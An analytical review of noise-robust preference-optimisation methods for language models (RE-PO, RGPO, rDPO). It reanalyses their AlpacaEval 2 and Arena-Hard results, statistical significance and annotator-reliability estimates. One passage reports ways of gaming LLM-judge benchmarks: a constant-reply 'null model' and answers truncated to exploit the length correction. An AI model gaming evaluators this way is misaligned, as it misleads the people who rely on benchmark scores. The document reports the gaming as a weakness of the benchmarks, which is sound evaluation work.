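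The length-controlled win rate is the average probability over all prompts, recomputed with Δ set to zero. Suppose the first and last terms add up to −0.6 on some prompt, φ is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference. The length term is then 0.61, so the judge prefers the model's answer with a probability of 50%. Without the length term, the probability is 35%.

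Correcting for length can reverse a ranking. For their SimPO paper, Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with both CPO and DPO, and the CPO model's answers were about 80% longer. CPO had a higher raw win rate than DPO (28.8% against 24.9%) but a lower length-controlled win rate (23.8% against 26.8%).

### Arena-Hard

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena. They used GPT-4 Turbo to check each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for expert knowledge. They discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and drew two prompts from each of 250 topics. Most of the 500 prompts are technical problems.

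The reference answers come from the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and the usual judge is GPT-4 Turbo. The judge first writes its own solution, then compares the two answers on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. It rates every pair in both orders, giving 1,000 ratings per model. A Bradley–Terry model converts these into a win rate, with strong losses counting more than slight ones.

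Arena-Hard originally had no correction for length. Asking Llama-3.1-70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. Li and colleagues added a "style control" that adjusts for length, headings, bold text and lists. With this control, the same request lowered the score from 41.7 to 39.8. Cao and colleagues report win rates without style control, so longer answers could account for part of any gain on Arena-Hard.

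### Trust in the two benchmarks

People can manipulate both the raw and the corrected scores. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 for a "null model", which gives the same reply to every prompt. Dubois and colleagues exploited the length correction more crudely, by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and leaving intact only good ones about as long as the reference. The regression attributed the losses to shortness, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ lowered it to 12.2%. Cao and colleagues did nothing of this kind, but ordinary training can also unintentionally fit a model to a judge's preferences.

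Both benchmarks use reference answers from 2023, so by 2026 neither could distinguish between the leading models in this form. They are still useful for comparing the models Cao and colleagues trained, which all score below 50%, and AlpacaEval 2 remained the main test in RE-PO's 2026 conference paper.

The main reason to trust the benchmarks is that they agree with the votes on Chatbot Arena. The length correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with those votes from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, but these models differed greatly in strength, which makes them easy to rank. On 20 of the strongest models, Li and colleagues measured 0.92 for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 0.93 for Arena-Hard. Two copies of one model that differ only in their training loss are even harder to rank.

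The size of a win rate also depends on the judge. In a test by Dubois and colleagues, Mistral Large scored 33% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, 28% with Claude 3 Opus, and 46% when it judged itself. The ranking of the five models in that test was the same with all three judges.

### Reward models labelled the training pairs

Cao and colleagues took their training data from the SimPO project, where Meng and colleagues had used UltraFeedback's prompts but not its answers or GPT-4 labels. The scoring bug that Wu describes therefore does not directly affect these pairs. For each prompt, Meng and colleagues sampled five new answers from the model they were about to train and scored them with a reward model. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The reward model was PairRM for Mistral and the stronger ArmoRM for the Llama dataset that Cao and colleagues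 used.

One reward model labelled each dataset, so Cao and colleagues were right to assume a "virtual annotator". RE-PO had no careful annotators to distinguish from careless ones, and could rank labels only by the model's margins.

A reward model's mistakes follow from the text, not from misclicks or fatigue. It may, for example, score lists or a confident tone too highly. The model in training can learn these patterned errors, and RE-PO then gives the wrong labels a high w.

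The labels may also contain fewer errors than the 20–40% that motivates the method, because Meng and colleagues kept only the highest- and lowest-scored of five answers. If quality and scoring errors both follow normal distributions with the same spread, the reward model would rank 75% of random pairs correctly, but about 92% of pairs selected this way.

Meng and colleagues also found that replacing PairRM with ArmoRM, a better labeller, raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on Llama from 40.3% to 48.2%, a larger gain than any RE-PO achieved on that measure. ArmoRM's labels may simply match the judge's preferences more closely, but the result suggests that the choice of labels matters a great deal on this benchmark.

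### The scores

The table gives the scores from the October 2025 version of the paper, in percent, without and with RE-PO.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 21.1 | 16.5 | 10.0 |
| Mistral, DPO | 28.5 → 35.5 | 28.6 → 33.0 | 12.4 → 14.7 |
| Mistral, IPO | 30.8 → 32.9 | 28.0 → 30.5 | 11.5 → 12.0 |
| Mistral, SimPO | 28.3 → 30.4 | 29.7 → 32.9 | 13.6 → 15.6 |
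| Mistral, CPO | 26.3 → 27.6 | 26.4 → 27.8 | 13.5 → 14.7 |
| Llama, before training | 29.7 | 29.9 | 19.5 |
| Llama, DPO | 40.8 → 44.1 | 42.9 → 46.2 | 23.4 → 28.8 |
| Llama, IPO | 43.6 → 48.3 | 41.6 → 48.6 | 27.0 → 29.0 |
| Llama, SimPO | 44.5 → 46.9 | 37.1 → 39.4 | 20.8 → 23.1 |
| Llama, CPO | 35.9 → 40.1 | 40.3 → 43.8 | 25.7 → 28.3 |

RE-PO's average gain is 3.4 points on each AlpacaEval 2 measure and 2.3 points on Arena-Hard. Its largest gain on AlpacaEval 2 is 7.0 points, both for DPO on Mistral (length-controlled win rate) and for IPO on Llama (raw win rate). The October abstract gives 7.0 as the largest gain on both benchmarks, but the largest on Arena-Hard is 5.4. The main table of the conference version leaves out the Arena-Hard scores.

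The conference version also compares RE-PO with label smoothing, an older remedy that uses the loss L_w with the same fixed w for every pair, without identifying which labels are wrong. When w is 0.9 and the model gives a label a probability of 0.05, label smoothing pushes the model towards that label with a strength of 0.85, compared with 0.27 for RE-PO. Label smoothing did better than RE-PO in two cells of the table, CPO on Mistral and the length-controlled score of SimPO on Llama.

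Cao and colleagues suggest that the gains are larger on Llama because stronger models make better use of a cleaner signal. The average gain on Arena-Hard is 3.1 points on Llama and 1.5 on Mistral, but the average length-controlled gains on AlpacaEval 2 are close, at 3.7 and 3.1. The labeller also changed along with the model. If RE-PO works by reducing the influence of wrong labels, it should have had more of them to correct on Mistral, where the weaker reward model supplied the labels.

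### How much could be chance

A score based on 805 prompts is imprecise. If the model either won or lost on each prompt, its measured win rate would have a standard error of √(v(1 − v)/805), where v is the true win rate. That is 1.6 points at 30% and 1.8 at 45%. The judge gives probabilities instead, which vary somewhat less, and Meng and colleagues report standard errors of 1.3 to 1.4 points for DPO and SimPO on these two models.

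If two scores each have a standard error of 1.4 points and vary independently, their difference has a standard error of 2.0 points. Both versions answer the same prompts, however, so part of the error cancels. If their results on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference would be 1.4 points.

A gain of at least twice its standard error is unlikely to be chance. If the two models' scores are independent, that threshold is 4.0 points, and three of the eight length-controlled gains reach it (DPO on Mistral, and IPO and CPO on Llama). If the correlation is 0.5, the threshold falls to 2.8 points and DPO on Llama reaches it too. Anyone with the judge's verdicts on each prompt could calculate the actual correlation.

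Meng and colleagues report 95% intervals for DPO on Arena-Hard of about ±1.4 points with Mistral and ±2.3 with Llama. By that standard, DPO's 5.4-point gain from RE-PO on Llama is too large to be explained by the benchmark's choice of prompts. The other Arena-Hard gains are borderline or smaller.

RE-PO came out ahead in every comparison, which is better evidence for it than most of the individual gains. If RE-PO made no difference, it would have a 1 in 256 chance of winning all eight comparisons on a given measure. The other two measures add less evidence than they seem to, because they score the same 16 trained models.

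These calculations account only for the choice of prompts. Training the same model again with the data in a different order would also change its answers, and order may matter particularly for RE-PO, which can barely detect wrong labels in the first batches. Cao and colleagues report no repeated training runs for the scores, but they trained every combination three times to measure running time. Scoring those models would have provided an estimate of how much the results vary between runs.

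### The settings behind the seven-point gain

RE-PO's largest length-controlled gain is for DPO on Mistral, the same combination Cao and colleagues used to choose RE-PO's settings. They varied the starting reliability η and the update rate α, and scored each trained model on the same benchmarks used to measure the gain.

| Starting η | α | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
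|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 35.5 | 33.0 | 14.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 30.9 | 31.7 | 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 31.1 | 33.3 | 12.4 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 31.4 | 32.0 | 11.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 30.9 | 27.8 | 12.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 30.1 | 27.2 | 13.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 14.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 31.1 | 28.9 | 12.8 |
| Plain DPO | | 28.5 | 28.6 | 12.4 |

The figures in the main table come from the first row. The other seven settings average 31.3% on the length-controlled measure, which is 2.8 points above plain DPO, compared with 7.0 for the first row. On Arena-Hard they average 12.8%, only 0.4 points above plain DPO, and two score below plain DPO.

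The best of several noisy scores tends to overstate how good that setting is. If all eight settings were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 1.3 points, the best score would exceed the true value by 1.9 points on average. The chosen setting is 4.2 points above the average of the others, so part of its lead may be real, but only repeated runs could establish how much.

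Cao and colleagues argue that the score peaks at 0.9 because starting η at 0.99 puts too much trust in wrong labels, while starting it at 0.55 slows learning by treating the data as highly unreliable. The three other starting values imply very different losses but give nearly the same length-controlled score, whereas this trade-off would usually produce a gradual rise and fall. At the first step, the push towards a label is η − 0.5, which is 0.49 for a start at 0.99 and 0.05 for a start at 0.55. The optimiser evens out much of this difference in scale, but the maximum loss for a single label also differs, at 4.6 and 0.8 respectively. There may be a narrow peak between 0.75 and 0.99, but one run at each value is weak evidence for it.

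The raw scores make the peak look stranger. Starting at 0.75 gives 33.3%, slightly more than the 33.0% from starting at 0.9. The judge therefore preferred the two models' answers about equally often, and the 4.4-point difference between their length-controlled scores comes from the correction for length. The model that started at 0.9 probably wrote shorter answers. Doing equally well with fewer words is a merit, but it has no obvious connection with finding wrong labels.

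The ablation has no run with α at 0, which would keep η fixed. Comparing such a run with plain DPO would measure the effect of the ceiling on the loss, and comparing it with the chosen setting would measure the effect of learning η. The closest run, with α at 0.001, beat plain DPO by 2.4 points on the length-controlled measure but trailed it by 0.8 points on the raw one.

Cao and colleagues used the settings from this search for the other seven combinations of model and method, so the gains there should be less inflated by selection. Those gains average 2.9 length-controlled points, almost the same as the average for the unselected settings on Mistral. Just under three points is therefore a better estimate of the typical gain than seven. For IPO, SimPO and CPO, the gain still combines the effect of handling label errors with the effect of the change of loss described in the previous section.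 DPO on Llama avoids both problems, and RE-PO improved it by 3.3 points on each AlpacaEval 2 measure and 5.4 on Arena-Hard.

### Stronger baselines on the same data

Meng and colleagues had already trained Llama on the same ArmoRM-labelled pairs. They reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.2% with plain DPO and 53.7% with plain SimPO. Cao and colleagues report 44.1% for DPO with RE-PO, and every score in their RE-PO table is below 53.7%.

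The two papers' scores are not directly comparable. Before any further training, Llama scored 26.0% in one paper and 29.7% in the other, and Mistral scored 17.1% and 21.1%. These differences must therefore come from the evaluation, for example from how the models sampled their answers, and they are larger than the typical gain from RE-PO.

But the evaluation does not explain why DPO improved Llama so much less in the RE-PO paper, where the untrained model started higher. Plain DPO added 22.2 points in the SimPO paper and 11.1 in the RE-PO paper, where adding RE-PO raised the gain to 14.4. Tuning is a likely reason. In the SimPO paper, every method was tuned over four learning rates, and DPO also over three values of β. The RE-PO paper lists one learning rate for all methods and a β of 0.01 for DPO and its variants. On Mistral, though, plain DPO scored 1.7 points higher in the RE-PO paper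 than in the SimPO paper, and plain IPO 10.5 points higher, so the RE-PO paper's baselines are not uniformly weak.

A three-point gain is hard to interpret when two versions of the same method differ by this much. RE-PO changes the size and distribution of the training updates, so it could partly make up for a poorly chosen learning rate or β. Tuning DPO and RE-PO equally, on prompts outside the benchmark, would show whether the gain remains.

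### From a higher win rate to a truer preference

A higher win rate means that GPT-4 Turbo chose the model's answers more often. To attribute this to recovering true preferences, we would also need to know that the labels RE-PO down-weighted were wrong and that down-weighting them caused the improvement. Changing the loss can raise the win rate even without a model of label errors. SimPO has no such model, yet it beat DPO by 5.5 points on the ArmoRM-labelled pairs in experiments by Meng and colleagues.

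The judge's preferences also make the gains harder to interpret. When PairRM and GPT-4 Turbo disagree about a pair, RE-PO gains by matching GPT-4 Turbo's preference, whichever response people would prefer. If the two share a bias, down-weighting the labels that reflect it could lower the score even as the trained model moved closer to what people want.

People could check the down-weighted labels by comparing the two answers in a few hundred pairs, some with a low w and some with a high one, without seeing the labels. If w is accurate, they should disagree with about nine in ten of the labels with a w of 0.1. Two hundred such pairs would give that share a standard error of about two percentage points. Choosing pairs with answers of similar length would rule out the possibility that w merely detects long answers.

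A second experiment could test whether the gain comes from giving incorrect labels less weight, by shuffling the weights w among pairs in the same batch with the same model confidence p. This requires several annotators with different reliabilities η, because with a single η, pairs with the same p all have the same w. The reward-model datasets have only one annotator each. MultiPref has 227 human annotators, and Cao and colleagues also trained on it, although a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, again judged the results.

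## MultiPref: two methods judge the same 227 annotators

MultiPref records who gave each label, so unlike the reward-model datasets, it can be used to test whether that information helps. Two research groups have used these records to estimate the annotators' reliability, with very different results. Cao and colleagues put most annotators close to 1, while Huang and colleagues got an average of 0.646.

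### Four opinions on every pair

MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of answers to 5,323 prompts. Each pair has four labels, for a total of 41,844, or about 184 for each of the 227 annotators. Zhang and colleagues count only 189 annotators, all from the recruitment site Prolific, while the other papers count 227.

According to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), the annotators separately judged helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and their overall preference. *ResponseRank* adds that they marked each preference as clear or slight and gave reasons. They could also choose a tie, and did so in 26% of the labels that remained after *ResponseRank* excluded long answers. Huang and colleagues report that annotators said they were absolutely confident in 69% of labels, and not confident or guessing in only 4%.

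### RE-PO with one reliability per annotator

Cao and colleagues trained Mistral and Llama on MultiPref with plain DPO and with RE-PO, which this time used a separate η for each annotator. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2 with its usual judge, then again with another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The table gives the win rates in percent, without and with RE-PO.

| Model and judge | Length-controlled | Raw |
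|---|---|---|
| Mistral, usual judge | 28.8 → 31.8 | 26.4 → 28.8 |
| Mistral, DeepSeek | 30.2 → 32.9 | 27.1 → 30.3 |
| Llama, usual judge | 36.7 → 41.1 | 39.3 → 44.4 |
| Llama, DeepSeek | 36.3 → 40.4 | 38.5 → 42.7 |

The two judges agree closely, so the gains are unlikely to depend on which judge is used, but they could still come from a lucky training run. By the thresholds in the previous section, Llama's length-controlled gain of 4.4 points is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts, and Mistral's gain of 3.0 is borderline. Neither is clearly larger than RE-PO's gain over DPO with one virtual annotator, which was 3.3 points on Llama and 7.0 on Mistral.

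RE-PO also makes little use of the fact that four people labelled each pair, because each w depends only on the model's p and one annotator's η. Suppose the model is undecided about a pair (p = 0.5), and four annotators with a reliability of 0.9 vote three to one. Dawid and Skene's method would combine the votes into odds of 81 to 1 for the majority's answer, which leaves the dissenting label about a 1% chance of being right. RE-PO gives all four labels a w of 0.9. The majority's labels can lower the dissenter's w only indirectly, by changing the model's p if they come up earlier in training. RE-PO's likelihood also doesn't cover ties, and Cao and colleagues don't say how they handled them.

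### A majority near 1 and a low tail

Cao and colleagues plotted the final η of all 227 annotators for both models and for four starting values between 0.80 and 0.99. In all eight histograms, most values are close to 1 and a minority are well below it. They interpret this low tail as noisy annotators whom RE-PO has found and discounted, and point out that it remains even when every annotator starts at 0.99.

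The height of the main group is less informative because it depends on the starting value of η. A higher starting value moves the peak closer to 1 and narrows it, whereas under the conditions of Cao and colleagues' theorem the starting value would make no difference. Nothing in the update pulls η back towards the starting value, although Cao and colleagues call it a prior mean. Its influence persists because labels on pairs where the model predicts no preference leave η unchanged.

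The low tail may be partly due to the moving average, which weights recent labels heavily. Three labels with a w of 0.1, each in its own batch near the end of training, would lower an annotator's η from 0.95 to 0.72, but would lower a plain average over 184 labels only to 0.94. Some annotators could therefore be in the tail because a few of their last labels differed from the model's predictions. The histograms show a tail every time, but not whether it contains the same people. Comparing each annotator's η across runs with the data in a different order would show whether it does.

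If the final estimates of annotator reliability (η) explain the gain, most of it must come from discounting labels from annotators with low η, because RE-PO hardly differs from DPO when η is near 1. When the model gives a label a probability of 0.1, DPO pushes the model towards that label with a strength of 0.90. RE-PO pushes with a strength of 0.82 if the annotator's η is 0.99, and 0.04 if η is 0.6.

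### RGPO settles the votes before training

Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which Huang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, estimates reliability from the votes alone, before any training starts. It uses only the helpfulness judgements and reduces each one to A, B or a tie.

RGPO begins with the Dawid–Skene procedure, with three possible truths for each pair: A is better, B is better, or the two are tied. This produces a probability for each truth and a three-by-three confusion matrix C_k for each annotator k. The annotator's reliability score is the average of the matrix's diagonal,

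ρ_k = ( C_k(A, A) + C_k(tie, tie) + C_k(B, B) ) / 3.

The most probable truth becomes the pair's new label, and RGPO drops the pair if that truth is a tie. For the pairs that remain, it measures how far the annotators agree, ignoring anyone who voted for a tie. Let m be the sum of the scores of those who voted for A, divided by the sum for everyone who voted for A or B. The agreement s and the pair's weight are then

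s = 1 + m log₂ m + (1 − m) log₂(1 − m),

weight = ½ (1 + tanh(s/λ)).

Agreement is 1 when the vote is unanimous and 0 when the two sides have equal total scores. The constant λ, which is 1 in the main experiments, controls how much the weights vary. Training minimises the DPO loss multiplied by the weight, and the same weighting works for SimPO and IPO. Unlike RE-PO, RGPO sets each pair's label and weight once and does not revise them during training.

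### A 3-to-2 vote, worked through

Huang and colleagues motivate RGPO with an example in which three annotators prefer one answer and two prefer the other. Training on the majority vote would treat this pair as if all five annotators had agreed.

Suppose the three prefer A, and all five annotators have the following made-up confusion matrix.

| Truth | Votes A | Votes tie | Votes B |
|---|---|---|---|
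| A is better | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Tie | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| B is better | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

If A is better, the probability of these five votes is 0.75³ × 0.10², or 0.0042. If the truth is a tie, it is 0.35⁵, or 0.0053, and if B is better, it is 0.0006. If all three possibilities were equally likely before the votes, the probability is now 52% for a tie, 42% for A and 6% for B. RGPO drops the pair, although nobody voted for a tie.

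Now let one of the three who chose A be more careful, with 0.90, 0.60 and 0.90 on the diagonal and the remaining probability split evenly in each row. The probability of A rises to 61%, a tie falls to 36% and B to 3%, so the pair stays in the data with A as the chosen answer. The careful annotator has a score of 0.80 and the others have 0.60. This gives

m = (0.80 + 0.60 + 0.60) / (0.80 + 4 × 0.60) = 0.625,

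s = 0.046, and a weight of 0.523.

This pair counts 59% as much as a unanimous pair, which has a weight of 0.881. Even an evenly split pair would count 57% as much, because the weight cannot fall below 0.5. The weighting is therefore a milder correction than dropping a pair.

The weight also doesn't use the probabilities from the Dawid–Skene step. In the example, A is 18 times as likely as B to be the better answer, yet the weight is close to its minimum. Dawid and Skene's method multiplies the evidence from each vote, but m only adds up the scores, so a score of 0.80 counts a third more than a score of 0.60.

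### Scores on MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref and on the unfiltered HelpSteer2 labels, which cover 11,824 pairs. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, so each annotator's vote goes to the answer they scored higher. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the models. The table gives the results in percent, without and with RGPO. The baselines use an unweighted vote.

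| Data, model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 30.3 | 31.6 | 36.9 |
| MultiPref, Llama, DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 39.5 → 40.7 | 43.7 → 46.6 |
| MultiPref, Llama, SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 52.6 → 53.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 |
| MultiPref, Llama, IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 43.1 → 43.8 | 51.9 → 53.1 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama, DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 29.0 → 29.4 | 35.0 → 36.7 |
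| HelpSteer2, Llama, SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 12.3 → 25.6 | 6.1 → 26.1 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama, IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 31.3 → 32.6 | 40.0 → 41.8 |
| Qwen, before training | 49.1 | 43.3 | 74.4 |
| MultiPref, Qwen, DPO | 50.8 → 52.0 | 49.7 → 51.2 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| MultiPref, Qwen, SimPO | 73.1 → 80.1 | 69.1 → 85.4 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| MultiPref, Qwen, IPO | 54.6 → 55.8 | 57.9 → 59.1 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen, DPO | 44.3 → 46.4 | 40.3 → 39.8 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
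| HelpSteer2, Qwen, SimPO | 31.0 → 38.5 | 23.3 → 31.4 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen, IPO | 47.6 → 48.2 | 40.6 → 40.0 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

RGPO raised all twelve length-controlled win rates, but four other scores fell, all with Qwen, although Huang and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent across all benchmarks. On MultiPref, the Arena-Hard score fell by 1.1 points with DPO and 0.4 with IPO. On HelpSteer2, the raw win rate fell by about half a point with each method.

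Most of the average gain comes from SimPO, whose length-controlled win rate rose by an average of 7.2 points, compared with 1.5 for DPO and IPO. On HelpSteer2, plain SimPO made both models much worse, and RGPO recovered only part of the loss. Llama's Arena-Hard score was 36.9 before training, 6.1 after plain SimPO and 26.1 after SimPO with RGPO. SimPO's large gain with Qwen on MultiPref came with longer answers. The raw win rate went from below the length-controlled rate to above it, which happens when a model's answers grow longer than the reference answers.

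Huang and colleagues mark eight of the twelve length-controlled gains as statistically significant, but list only one random seed in their settings. Their test of λ suggests how much one run can vary. They trained Llama with DPO and RGPO at six values of λ and obtained length-controlled win rates between 36.1% and 39.1%, with no clear trend. Raising λ from 2.5 to 3 barely changes the weights (a unanimous pair's weight falls from 0.69 to 0.66), but the win rate rose by 2.7 points, as much as RGPO gained over plain DPO with the same model and data.

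### Which part of RGPO helps

An ablation on the same combination, DPO on Llama with MultiPref, separates the Dawid–Skene step from the weighting.

| Version | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 35.6 | 39.5 | 43.7 |
| Weights only | 35.8 | 39.0 | 42.5 |
| Dawid–Skene labels only | 37.5 | 40.1 | 45.4 |
| Both (RGPO) | 38.3 | 40.7 | 46.6 |

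Weights alone barely changed the length-controlled win rate and lowered the other two scores, while the new labels alone produced more than half of each gain. Huang and colleagues also tried harsher weights, using the agreement s as the weight so that contested pairs counted for very little. The length-controlled win rate then fell to 35.5%, no better than plain DPO.

The Dawid–Skene step reverses some labels and drops some pairs, and the ablation does not separate their effects. Dropping pairs is a large change, since RGPO makes 29% of MultiPref pairs ties, compared with 12% for an unweighted vote. On HelpSteer2, the share rises from 12% to 32%. Huang and colleagues conclude that RGPO recognises ambiguous pairs on which the ordinary vote forces a decision. But the worked example showed that an inferred tie can simply mean a split vote. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators had strong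 preferences in opposite directions on 11% of MultiPref pairs, and a tie would describe those pairs badly.

Because it has more ties, RGPO trains on 7,424 MultiPref pairs instead of 9,177, a reduction of 19%. This also explains why the training time per epoch falls by 19%, from 4,125 to 3,355 seconds, a drop that Huang and colleagues attribute partly to the weighting. Fewer pairs also mean fewer updates, which could itself limit the damage for a method as unstable as SimPO was on HelpSteer2. Dropping an equal number of pairs at random would control for this.

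Huang and colleagues compared RGPO with a simpler filter, which discards labels whose annotators said they were not confident or were guessing. The filter raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 35.6% to 36.1% and its Arena-Hard score from 43.7% to 45.2%, but lowered its raw win rate from 39.5% to 38.7%. RGPO did better on all three measures. The comparison is uneven, because the filter removed only 4% of the labels.

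A fairer baseline would count every annotator equally and drop the pairs with the closest votes. *ResponseRank* offers some evidence that this could work. It trained reward models on one MultiPref label per pair and used plain agreement among the four annotators as a sign of how strong each preference was. This raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, from 52.6% to 55.6% over 30 runs. Using the annotators' own distinction between clear and slight preferences added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Agreement is therefore a useful signal on MultiPref even without estimating each annotator's reliability.

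HelpSteer2 cannot show that individual reliability matters, because the public data does not identify the annotators. Huang and colleagues treated each of the six positions in the list of labels as one annotator. Zhang and colleagues report that about 1,000 people did the labelling, so each position mixes the work of many people. The six scores range from 0.479 to 0.699, and Huang and colleagues argue that the positions capture real differences in behaviour. But the scores may differ because the positions contain different pairs. If only disputed pairs received extra labels, for instance, the later positions would contain harder cases. RGPO's gains on HelpSteer2 more likely come from removing contested pairs than from identifying reliable annotators.

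### Why the reliabilities differ

On MultiPref, Huang and colleagues' scores form a roughly bell-shaped distribution, with most annotators between 0.5 and 0.8. These scores measure something different from RE-PO's η, although both are called reliability.

| | RGPO | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Possible truths for a pair | A, B or tie | A or B |
| Evidence | Votes of the other annotators | The model's preference |
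| Value for random answers | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Value for someone who always finds the better answer but never calls a tie | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Effect of few labels | Extreme values | η stays near its starting value |
| Reported values | Mean of 0.646 | Most near 1, with a low tail |

Ties explain a good part of the gap. RGPO's score gives the tie row of the matrix the same weight as the other two, so an annotator who always picks the better answer but never calls a tie scores only 0.67. The average of 0.646 could come from annotators who seldom choose the worse answer. Guessing also scores differently on the two scales. A score of 0.646 is 47% of the way from guessing to perfection, which corresponds to an η of 0.73 on RE-PO's scale.

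That is still far below 1, and most of the remaining gap probably comes from close pairs. In RGPO each pair has one fixed truth, so two people who disagree cannot both be right. RE-PO lets the preference vary from label to label, so two perfectly reliable annotators can disagree on a close pair. When the four annotators split two against two and the model is undecided, RE-PO gives each label a w equal to its annotator's η, so nobody's reliability changes. RGPO has to count at least two of the four as wrong, and all four if it infers a tie.

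The two methods can also judge the same vote differently because they use different evidence. Suppose a chemist notices an error that the other three annotators missed. RGPO will probably treat the chemist's vote as a mistake, unless the chemist's record elsewhere is much better than theirs. RE-PO will credit the chemist if the model has learned to recognise such errors, but otherwise it may also count the vote against the chemist. Both methods treat a bias that most annotators share as the truth.

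The two low tails probably contain different annotators. Huang and colleagues traced most scores below 0.4 to people who had labelled very few pairs. Someone with only three labels, for example, may never have seen a pair where B was better, which leaves one row of the matrix without data. In RE-PO, by contrast, people with few labels mostly stay near the starting η of 0.9. Three labels with a w of 0.5, each in its own batch, lower it only to 0.79. RE-PO's low tail is more likely to contain people who labelled many pairs and often disagreed with the model, especially towards the end of training. They may have been careless, but they may also have had expertise or unusual taste.

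Both groups have published their code, so anyone could run the two methods on the same MultiPref judgements and compare the values they give the 227 annotators. Huang and colleagues used the helpfulness judgements, but Cao and colleagues do not specify which they used. MultiPref also records which annotators have a graduate degree in the relevant field, but neither paper reports whether they score higher than the ordinary crowdworkers. Another test of RE-PO would be to shuffle the annotators' identities among the labels before training. If the win rate stayed at 41.1%, the gain over DPO would come from the shape of the loss, not from knowing who gave each label.

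## Robust losses that do not infer a consensus: rDPO, Hölder-DPO and ROPO

A rival family of methods tries to learn the same model from noisy labels as from clean ones by relying only on the shape of the loss. These methods do not model the annotators, which is practical because many preference datasets do not record who gave which label. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that practitioners' remedies for noise had little theory behind them, and propose a loss with a proven limit on how much noise can harm the result. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, set a higher standard. They argue that a robust method should learn the same model even when many labels are wrong, and that it should then be possible to use that model to find the wrong labels without manual checking.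 *ROPO* (2024) also removes suspect pairs during training.

These methods describe noise with a rate ε, the probability that a label is flipped. An annotator with reliability η has ε = 1 − η.

### Label smoothing and rDPO

Label smoothing, also known as conservative DPO (cDPO), gives every label the same fixed confidence, 1 − ε:

L = −(1 − ε) log σ(S) − ε log σ(−S).

If p = σ(S) is the probability the model gives to the label, the negative gradient of the loss with respect to S is 1 − p − ε. This reaches zero at p = 1 − ε, so with ε = 0.1 the model stops at a probability of 0.9 for any label it could otherwise memorise, whether the label is right or wrong.

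Label smoothing limits the damage from a single wrong label, but it also makes the model underconfident about the consensus. In the earlier example of a pair with many labels, a fifth of them wrong, DPO converges to a probability of 0.80 for the better answer, while label smoothing converges to 0.74. The wrong labels already pull the probability toward 0.5, and smoothing pulls it further.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the swapped loss instead of adding it. If D(S) = −log σ(S) is the DPO loss, their robust DPO (rDPO) minimises

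L = ( (1 − ε) D(S) − ε D(−S) ) / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the DPO loss on the correct label. Let A be the DPO loss for the correct label and B the loss for the wrong one. With probability 1 − ε the observed label is correct, and the loss is ((1 − ε)A − εB) / (1 − 2ε). With probability ε it is wrong, and the loss is ((1 − ε)B − εA) / (1 − 2ε). In the weighted average the B terms cancel, and the coefficient of A is ((1 − ε)² − ε²) / (1 − 2ε), which equals 1.

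For example, suppose the model favours the better answer by a margin of 5 and ε is 0.1. The DPO loss is 0.007 for a correct label and 5.007 for a wrong one. The rDPO loss is −0.618 for a correct label and 5.632 for a wrong one, so its average is 0.9 × (−0.618) + 0.1 × 5.632 = 0.007, which equals the DPO loss for a correct label.

The cancellation works only if ε equals the actual noise rate and that rate is the same for every pair. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that the rate is known, and suggest tuning it in practice. If the true rate is 0.2 and the developer assumes 0.1, the model converges to a probability of 0.875 on pairs where the better answer is certain. If the true rate is 0.1 and the developer assumes 0.2, the average push towards the better answer never falls below about 0.17, however large the margin is.

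Even with the right ε, rDPO needs more data to learn from noisy labels than DPO needs with clean ones. In a simplified model, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues find that it needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much. The factor is 1.6 at a noise rate of 0.1 and 25 at 0.4.

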